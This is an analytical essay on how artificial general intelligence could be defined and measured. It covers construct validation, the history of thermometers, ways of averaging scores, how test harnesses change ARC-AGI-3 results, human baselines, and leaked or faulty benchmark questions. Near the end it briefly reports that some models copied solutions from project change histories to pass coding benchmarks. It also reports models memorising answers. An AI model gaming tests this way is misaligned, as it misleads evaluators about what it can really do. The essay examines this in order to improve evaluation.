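*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares the study of AGI to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, in which researchers don't yet share standards for what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. If the comparison is right, more data may not end the disputes until someone develops a better theory.

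*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) suggests a more mundane cause. AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on testing people, even though that literature defines it. Researchers can fix this by drawing on that literature, and Hendrycks and colleagues made a start by building on a theory of human abilities.

But some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Los Angeles covers more land than New York but has fewer people, so which city is bigger depends on what "bigger" means. People can similarly define AGI by what a system could do, as Morris and colleagues do, or by the work it actually does. The better definition depends on its purpose. A labour ministry mostly needs to know what work machines are doing, while a safety regulator needs to know what a system could do if someone released it.

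Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI and related terms, from performing most economically valuable work to automating AI research. They also distinguish between when a system with some capability first exists, when companies put it into wide use, and when society measurably changes, which forecasters tend to treat as one event. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

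In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the RAND report cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires deployment. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so the two questions describe nearly the same thing and most of the 69-year gap probably comes from their wording. This counts against the idea that each researcher has a clear but different quantity in mind. Many seem to have no fixed quantity in mind, so clarifying the terms could bring some of them closer to agreement.

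The RAND report discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of its text, while people supplied outlines, checked facts and revised. They found invented references and misattributed quotations in the drafts, and say they checked every citation. Even so, the published version gives two very different definitions of "high-level machine intelligence", the term behind the 2047 figure: machines outperforming humans at every task, and machines doing most professions about as well as a typical human. This doesn't undermine the report's arguments, which readers can assess directly, but its figures need checking against the original surveys.

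Agreement seems plausible between measures of the same construct. For example, two research groups that both want to measure working memory can compare their tests and find out why the results differ. Agreement seems much less likely between measures of different constructs, such as learning efficiency and economic value, unless people first agree on what they want to know. Even a shared definition would not end every dispute. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

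### Does anyone need a threshold for AGI?

Some researchers would rather drop AGI as a goal than repair its definition. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Three bear directly on measurement. The "illusion of consensus" is the mistaken assumption that people who use the same word share a goal. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the choice of goal as purely technical when it is partly political. "Generality debt" builds up when researchers call a system general but put off deciding what exactly it should do, for whom, and how anyone would check. The other three traps are bad science, goals adopted for reasons other than merit, and the exclusion of other disciplines and communities.

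In the slides for their paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that a contested idea is a problem only if people ignore the tensions in it. So they object mainly to how people use the term AGI. A framework that openly states all five of its parts would at least avoid the illusion of consensus.

*Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, a Tech Policy Press article by one of the paper's co-authors, cites in support a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77% of the experts preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The poll is weak evidence about the concept, because someone could think AGI is well defined and still not want anyone to rush towards it.

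The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear milestone that anyone could act on, according to a summary of their essay by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They expect AI's effects to depend on slow diffusion through society rather than sudden breakthroughs. The history of electricity supports this argument for wages and productivity, although ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The argument is weaker for security, because a system that can break into computer networks may be dangerous even when it has only a handful of users.

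The usual reply, that governments and forecasters need some threshold, is right about governance but leaves open whether any threshold should be for general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues argue that planners should decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, and give two examples: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Leading AI companies similarly tie safety measures to particular dangerous capabilities. None of these thresholds is defined in terms of AGI.

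Forecasting platforms face a related difficulty. To take predictions about when AGI will arrive, a platform has to define exactly what will count, so that the question can eventually be settled. The resulting definition is narrower than what most people mean by AGI, and the question may no longer be the one users cared about. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the predicted dates too early, because a narrower target is easier to hit.

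A contract or law that uses the term "AGI" does need a threshold for it, because it makes money or duties depend on one. It's then worth asking whether any framework could supply a valid threshold.

### The argument that no framework can be validated

A simple argument concludes that none could:

1. To validate a measure, people have to compare its scores with a criterion.
2. For an AGI framework, the criterion is whether the tested systems really are AGI.
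3. No agreed case of AGI exists.
4. Therefore, nobody can validate an AGI framework.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about forecasts in their chapter on validation. They write that nobody can judge forecasters by their record at predicting AGI because AGI has not arrived, though some people say it has. The substitutes for such a record are poor. In one analysis of 95 predictions about AI, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had failed. Forecasters who accurately predict next year's benchmark scores may still be very wrong about AGI.

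The argument works better for forecasts than for tests. The main way to check a predicted date is to see whether the event happens then, but a test score has many implications, some of which people can check today.

### Measuring without a criterion

Psychologists devised construct validation for attributes that have no criterion. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies Cronbach and Meehl's version of it to language models. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory behind a construct its "nomological network."

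Freiesleben's example is reasoning, and he sets out four steps.

1. Draw the map. The researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or drawing conclusions from premises. They also state how reasoning should relate to other abilities: better reasoning should go with better working memory, and it should be independent of emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Its items should represent the task and be new to the models, and two independently built benchmarks for the same task should give similar results.
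3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models, and see whether the correlations match the map.
4. If they don't match, change the benchmarks or the map and try again.

None of these steps requires a system that everyone agrees can reason. Freiesleben also notes that AI researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, whereas psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

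Freiesleben prefers this approach to Borsboom's and Messick's. Borsboom's would require researchers to find reasoning inside a model, and so far they have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick's does little to clarify what "reasoning" means, though Freiesleben expects it to become more useful once the theory is better and the questions are more often legal or ethical.

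A weak point is where the map comes from. Freiesleben starts with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which describes people, and accepts that the map for language models may end up looking different. When the data and the map conflict, he thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmarks first, since the AI field is still learning how to design them. But always blaming the benchmarks could hide an important finding. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning and only four for working memory. Their tests may be poor, but language models may also reason well with little working memory.

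Borsboom has objected that even large correlations are not enough. Freiesleben replies that if real causes lie behind the scores, they should produce correlations, so the absence of the expected correlations counts against a framework. That seems right, but it means that checking the network of correlations is more useful for ruling out bad frameworks than for confirming good ones. Tests that all depend on reading skill could also produce a tidy pattern of correlations.

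### What thermometers can and can't teach

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how people improved thermometers for well over a century without any true temperature to compare them with. Early makers had to know how mercury expands as it warms before they could read temperature from the height of a mercury column, but they needed a working thermometer to learn how it expands. Readings also depended on the liquid. Makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on the tube and divided the space between them evenly, but where a mercury thermometer then showed 50 °C, an alcohol one showed about 44 °C.

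They got out of this circle gradually. People could already tell hot from cold by touch. Simple instruments without a scale agreed with touch in the obvious cases and were more consistent in the others, so it made sense to trust them over touch. With better instruments, investigators discovered that the temperature of boiling water varies more than they had assumed, and that the temperature of the steam above it is steadier.

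In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, whereas air thermometers gave nearly the same readings even when he filled them with air at different densities. He therefore preferred air thermometers. He could make this choice without knowing the true temperature, because if two thermometers of one type give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) developed a satisfactory theoretical definition of temperature only around the middle of the century.

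AGI researchers can borrow Regnault's method by checking whether two versions of a framework's tests give the same system the same result, but it is less clear that they can expect the same success. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, though scientists first had to separate it from the quantity of heat, with which they had long confused it. Better tests of general intelligence might likewise reveal several quantities where people now assume one.

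A thermometer measures temperature, but it doesn't determine what counts as hot: 45 °C is hot for bathwater and cold for an oven. Most people use "AGI" more like "hot" than like "temperature", to mark a point on a scale beyond which something matters. Even if researchers could rank AI systems very accurately, they would still have to choose where on the scale AGI begins.

### Criteria other than AGI itself

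The argument also leaves out criteria other than whether a system is AGI. Claims about what a framework's scores imply have their own criteria. In another of Freiesleben's examples, someone chooses a language model to fill in tax forms because it has a high reasoning score. The criterion here is whether models with higher scores fill in forms more accurately, which can be checked without knowing whether any of them is an AGI.

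That may be all the validity the person with the tax forms needs, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether AGI has arrived. Good predictions about many kinds of work would be more persuasive, at least to those who define AGI by economic value. Someone who follows Chollet could accept all those predictions and still ask how much training the system needed.

### Humans as the agreed case

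Humans are an obvious candidate for an agreed example of general intelligence, though not of AGI. In a February 2026 Comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence" and say that a pocket calculator lacks it, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

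Under any framework, a calculator should fail and an ordinary person should pass. If a calculator passes, that is a false positive, and testers can estimate how often false positives occur by testing more systems whose limits are well known. The human case is harder, because most well-educated adults would presumably miss the threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues set. Either that threshold is too high, or it marks something more demanding than the general intelligence that ordinary people have.

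The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the important step is assuming that humans have general intelligence at all. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that some people deny this, and set the view aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. Setting it aside is reasonable for anyone who already accepts the comparison with people that most of the frameworks use, but it won't persuade someone who thinks humans, too, have only a bundle of separate skills.

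The larger problem is whether a test that works on people measures the same thing in a machine, a property called measurement invariance. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that it doesn't. A psychologist giving someone an intelligence test assumes that the person has human intelligence and asks how much, whereas it is an open question whether a machine has any. Vocabulary size correlates with intelligence in children, but a model's designers fix its vocabulary. Practice also affects scores. According to the College Board, 20 hours of it add 115 points to a student's score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and a language model has had access to far more practice material than any student could memorise.

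Roitblat also argues that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it did. In one of his examples, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chequerboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. A system could discover that they cannot by trying every arrangement. It could also notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second gives an immediate answer for a larger board.

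The example shows the risk of relying on one test, but Roitblat's conclusion is too strong. A tester can use boards so large that trying every arrangement would take impossibly long. A system that still answers quickly is probably not trying them all. It might have memorised the trick, so the tester can also change the shapes. A pass never proves that a system used a general method, but a well-chosen series of tests can make the alternatives much less likely.

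The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more fundamental version of the objection on Daily Nous. He argues that a big enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He concedes that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says this doesn't matter because his point is about what intelligence is. He also argues that people judge others to be intelligent partly because they know a human brain produced the answers, and that knowing how a machine works and where it came from is evidence in the same way.

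He is right that this is evidence, which is why testers ask what was in a model's training data. But the principle doesn't determine how much such evidence should count against a machine that keeps succeeding on new kinds of problem. When another commenter asked whether good enough performance could ever be sufficient by itself, Maudlin answered no. So in his view, no framework that relies only on test results could establish AGI. Someone who follows Morris and colleagues would reject that.

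### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen and his co-authors go further and argue that current language models already are AGI. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no individual person has either. They also don't require a human way of thinking, which they consider irrelevant.

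Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence that some researchers use to judge general intelligence. The lowest is roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers think that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that people routinely credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

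If they are right, an agreed case of AGI should be available soon, but people have not yet reached agreement. When Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) put the question to readers of the philosophy blog, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replied first, saying that LLMs had had it for more than two years. The second reply was "No, of course not." Blog comments are not a survey, but these show that informed people disagree. The claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, which concerned much stronger models, have not ended the dispute either.

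Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Critics often point out that children learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and his co-authors reply that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed a single year. ARC Prize, however, defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns, so the difference between the two masters matters under its definition. Chen and his co-authors also deny that intelligence requires autonomy, which is part of the definition in OpenAI's charter, and compare language models to an oracle that only answers when asked. So even if their account of the models is accurate, it doesn't establish AGI under either definition.

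Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, finds a shift within the article. It begins by defining AGI through the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve a body, it dismisses the objection as bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because the two may have different thresholds. A ten-year-old presumably has general intelligence, but few people would say that AGI had arrived if a machine could do only what a ten-year-old can.

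Other critics reject the evidence. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. This objection is strong, and trials of real work can test it. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, a preprint version of the same argument, adds that recent claims depend on redefining what AGI has historically meant. This second objection is less convincing because the two founding definitions already differed.

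In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as comparable black boxes. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to intelligence, and establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

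Probably no machine could meet that standard, because some mechanism accounts for whatever a computer does. The same is presumably true of a brain, and a complete explanation of human behaviour would not make people less intelligent. It is also possible to know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing what it learned in order to do so. In Johnson's article, Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

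Even someone who accepts Chen and his co-authors' conclusion can't simply use today's models to validate AGI frameworks. A criterion has to be independent of the test, and their evidence consists largely of test results from conversations, olympiad problems and PhD-level questions. If a framework scored the same models highly on similar questions, the agreement would show little except that the questions were similar. Their conclusion would, however, count against strict frameworks. If GPT-5 was already an AGI, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold too high.

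### From tested systems to more capable ones

The argument that nobody can validate an AGI framework therefore fails as it stands, but a narrower problem remains. All the evidence about how machines' scores relate to their abilities comes from systems already tested. If AGI would be more capable than those systems, anyone using a framework to recognise it has to assume that its scores would relate to its abilities in the same way.

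Chang also describes a bad failure of this kind in the history of temperature. Mercury boils at about 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer is no use in a pottery kiln. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. To connect his clay scale to the ordinary one, he used the expansion of a piece of silver and assumed that the relations he found at lower temperatures continued in a straight line. His clay could rank kilns from cooler to hotter reasonably well, but the temperatures he calculated were badly wrong. He put the melting point of cast iron at the equivalent of almost 10,000 °C, while the modern figure is about 1,200 °C.

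The same could happen with an AGI framework. Suppose that, among models that score between 20% and 60%, each extra ten points go with ten more office tasks completed out of a hundred. A straight line would fit those results, but so might a curve that flattens out just above 60%, and the two would predict very different results for a model that scores 100%. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues argue that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20%. High scores may also be less trustworthy than low ones, because developers have had more time and reason to train for the test.

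Later investigators corrected Wedgwood with instruments based on other principles, such as the expansion of platinum, which agreed with each other far better than with his clay. AGI researchers can similarly compare results from several independent kinds of test. They can also use each new generation of models to check predictions made from the previous one. Suppose a relation between test scores and performance at work holds among models that score up to 60%. If it also predicts how a model at 70% performs, there is more reason to trust it at 80%. This never removes the gap entirely, since the most capable system always has the shortest record. People who think AGI is already here face the same gap whenever they use a framework to judge a system more capable than today's.

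## Checking how far the verdict depends on scoring and test conditions

Every AGI framework contains choices that its authors could reasonably have made differently, such as how to average the scores or which people to compare the system with. One way to check a framework is to change these choices and see whether the verdict changes. This requires no agreed example of AGI, and often no new tests. If the verdict changes, it depends on the choice as well as on the system. A verdict that stays the same through every change could still be wrong, since all the versions may share a flaw.

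### Averages and weak domains

Suppose two systems take tests in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues drew from human psychology. The first scores 58 out of 100 in every domain. The second scores 72.5 in eight domains and 0 in the other two. Both average 58, but their geometric means (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) are 58 and 0, because a single zero makes the product zero.

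Both averages belong to a family called the generalized mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the domain scores, and the exponent p determines how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 80 in one domain and 20 in another, these four values are 50, 40, 32 and 20.

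Nothing in the test results picks out one value of p. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, along with its average height between p = −1 and p = 1. This is what the curve looks like for the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues first published:

| Model | p = 1 (ordinary) | p = 0.5 | p = 0 (geometric) | p = −0.5 | p = −1 (harmonic) | Average height |
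|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because it scored 0 for storing long-term memories. It comes out as 16 because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. A floor of one point out of 100 seems just as defensible, given how rough the tests are, and would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39 and the average height of its curve from 24 to about 36. The measure was meant to avoid one arbitrary choice, but it depends heavily on the choice of floor, which is also arbitrary.

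Strict averages also magnify small disagreements about the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for storing memories and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55, compared with GPT-5's 16. The tests for that domain are among the least formal in the framework, so two graders could plausibly differ by that much about the same system.

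In support of the measure, Fourati observes that two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC benchmark, which is closer to the model's 24 on the measure than to its ordinary average of 58. This is weak support, because the ARC-AGI-2 percentages are not in the same units as either score, and an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average instead.

The choice of average can reverse a ranking even when no score is zero. Fourati also lists the scores of several models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The gap on a single test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2, is enough to cause the reversal.

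The main argument against letting strengths offset weaknesses is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties they list to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

On the other hand, if an assistant with amnesia can get by with good notes, someone who defines AGI by what a system can do has little reason to mark it down. Strict averages such as the geometric mean are also bad at tracking progress, because a system with one zero gets 0 overall whether its other scores are 10 or 100. And a machine may not need every ability on the list. For example, one of the speed tests in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework measures how many circles the system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds.

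Researchers could partly settle this by testing whether systems with poor memory fail at long projects even when they can take notes. Burnell and colleagues say such work still needs doing. The choice of average affects only some claims. A generalized mean can reach Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold of 100 only if every domain scores 100. GPT-5 therefore falls short under any of these averages, but the claim that it was more than halfway there depends on a lenient one.

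### The software around the model

In tests run by ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can continue from a shorter version (compaction).

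ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

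Scores from different harnesses can't be used to compare models. After Astra's release, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

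OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a larger effect.

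According to The Decoder, ARC Prize originally used a minimal harness to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the engineers who build a system around it. The concern is reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness handcrafted by people who already knew that game, when every leading model scored below 1% on the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 5 reportedly scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is the developers' own, and it is comparable with the official score only if they used the same games.

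Burnell and colleagues argue for testing whole systems, because a score for the bare model wouldn't represent how the product performs in use. They add that the human brain has modules too. But they admit that if a better harness makes a system more intelligent, then by the same logic a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning, seems fairer than a harness that discards it. Preserving the reasoning adds no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But a harness with instructions for a particular game supplies part of the answer.

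A tool for running code is a harder case because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game. A system that can write code could build its own copy of a game and try thousands of moves there without lowering its score. In a separate test with such a tool, Astra wrote models of the games and programs to search those models. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

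ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard results can be used to compare models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter results are usually more informative about what a company's product can do.

### The people in the comparison

A system's percentile depends on the people it is compared with as much as on the system itself. Suppose a system answers 70 out of 100 history questions correctly, and testers give the same questions to ten people under various conditions. Suppose also that paying people for each correct answer adds 5 points to everyone's score, and letting them use a search engine adds 15.

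| Ten people | Their scores | Share the system outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 35, 42, 48, 53, 57, 61, 64, 68, 74, 82 | 80% |
| The same people, paid for correct answers | 40, 47, 53, 58, 62, 66, 69, 73, 79, 87 | 70% |
| The same people, unpaid, with a search engine | 50, 57, 63, 68, 72, 76, 79, 83, 89, 97 | 40% |
| History graduates, unpaid, without a search engine | 58, 66, 69, 73, 76, 80, 83, 86, 90, 94 | 30% |

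The system gives the same answers in every row, but it is above the median in the first two and below it in the others. Chance also affects the results. The 80% in the first row is based on only ten people, so its standard error is about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a sample of 1,000.

ARC Prize's human baseline is easy to misread. The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who played in person in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. For the 25 public games, it lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. In two of the games, only two players reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% under the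 benchmark's scoring rule.

The human scores for the older ARC benchmarks need similar care. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), only two people were tested on the original private puzzles, and they scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, as for ARC-AGI-3, a human score of 100% means at least two testers solved each task.

The participants' effort probably affected the ARC-AGI-3 results too. They received a fixed fee of over $100 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, so giving up on a hard game and trying an easier one could pay better than persisting. More of them might have finished the hard games if the bonus had been larger or there had been no time limit.

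ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so players who gave up aren't counted for the levels they didn't finish. The "median human" whom Astra beat on 96% of levels is therefore the median successful human, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

ARC Prize changed the baseline after launch. It had used the second-best player on each level, but this was too sensitive to lucky runs, so it switched to the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for a poor result on another. It estimates that the two changes together added half a percentage point to scores.

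On a single level, though, the choice of baseline can change the score a lot. If the second-best player took 20 actions and the median player took 40, a system that took 40 scores 25% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. The overall effect on AI scores was probably small because most models at the time finished few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero under either baseline. The effect could be much larger for a system that finishes nearly all of them.

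### Leaked and faulty questions

Contamination means that a system encountered the test questions, their answers or something very similar during training. Hiding the test questions prevents direct memorisation, but developers can still train a system on large numbers of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains how this could work for the foundation's older puzzles. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that succeeded. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model would find few of the private ones unfamiliar.

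The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test that presented puzzles as grids of numbers. The model correctly matched the numbers to the colours they stand for in ARC puzzles, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how many points that added to its score. The paper concludes that private test questions should differ in kind from the public examples.

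One simple check is to report scores on public and private questions separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness, compared with its official score of 7.8%. A public score is therefore a poor substitute for a private one, perhaps because the public games are easier or because models have seen more of them.

Benchmark problems can also be faulty. OpenAI audited two popular programming benchmarks in 2026 and found serious faults in both. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and it passes if its solution satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently.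 They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%). The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so the percentage applies only to these hard cases.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test rejects any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that a programmer could only guess. If nobody could legitimately solve any of the 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

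OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a setting that wasn't in the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Models from all three companies could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of the problem in at least some cases.

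Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. When a test requires something that the task description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original solution has a large advantage, so faulty tests can favor the most contaminated model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), while human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

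The best model's pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the higher count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes were probably false positives, because some tests were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass them. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

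Neither benchmark is an AGI framework, but frameworks that use existing datasets inherit any faults in those datasets. For instance, if the answer key were wrong for 6% of the problems in GSM8K, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 94% and miss Hendrycks and colleagues' 95% pass mark for arithmetic, while a system that had memorised the key would pass.

### Reporting a range of verdicts

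Instead of publishing one score, an evaluator can show how the verdict varies across reasonable versions of the test:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough to be true or false, such as "this system is above the median adult in all ten faculties."
2. List the choices that could affect it, with the alternatives that an informed person might defend. These will usually include the average, the harness, the reasoning effort, the human sample and the set of questions. It's best to do this before seeing any results, so that nobody can leave out an inconvenient alternative.
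3. Work out the verdict for every combination, if possible. A new average or human subgroup only requires a new calculation, but a new harness requires new test runs. If those are too expensive, change one choice at a time and then try the strictest and most lenient combinations.
4. Repeat the calculation without the questions that reviewers found faulty, and separately for public and private questions.
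5. Publish the full range, and say which choices change the verdict.

Applied to the published results for GPT-5 and Astra, a simple version looks like this:

| Conclusion | Versions compared | True in | What changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reaches Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold of 100 | Five averages and the average height of the curve | 0 of 6 | None of these choices |
| GPT-5 scores at least 50 on the same scale | The same | 2 of 6 | The average |
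| Astra scores at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 | Two harnesses, six effort settings | 6 of 12 | The harness |
| Astra scores above 48%, the estimate for the average human tester | The same | 9 of 12 | Effort, but only with the Standard harness |

The last row is only approximate, because OpenAI based its estimate for humans on the public games, while Astra's scores come from a different set. The counts in the table aren't probabilities. Six more effort settings with the Provider Adapter would probably turn 9 of 12 into 15 of 18 without strengthening the evidence for the conclusion. The final column is more useful than the counts because it shows which choices someone would have to defend before relying on the verdict.

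## Checking the tests against systems whose abilities are known

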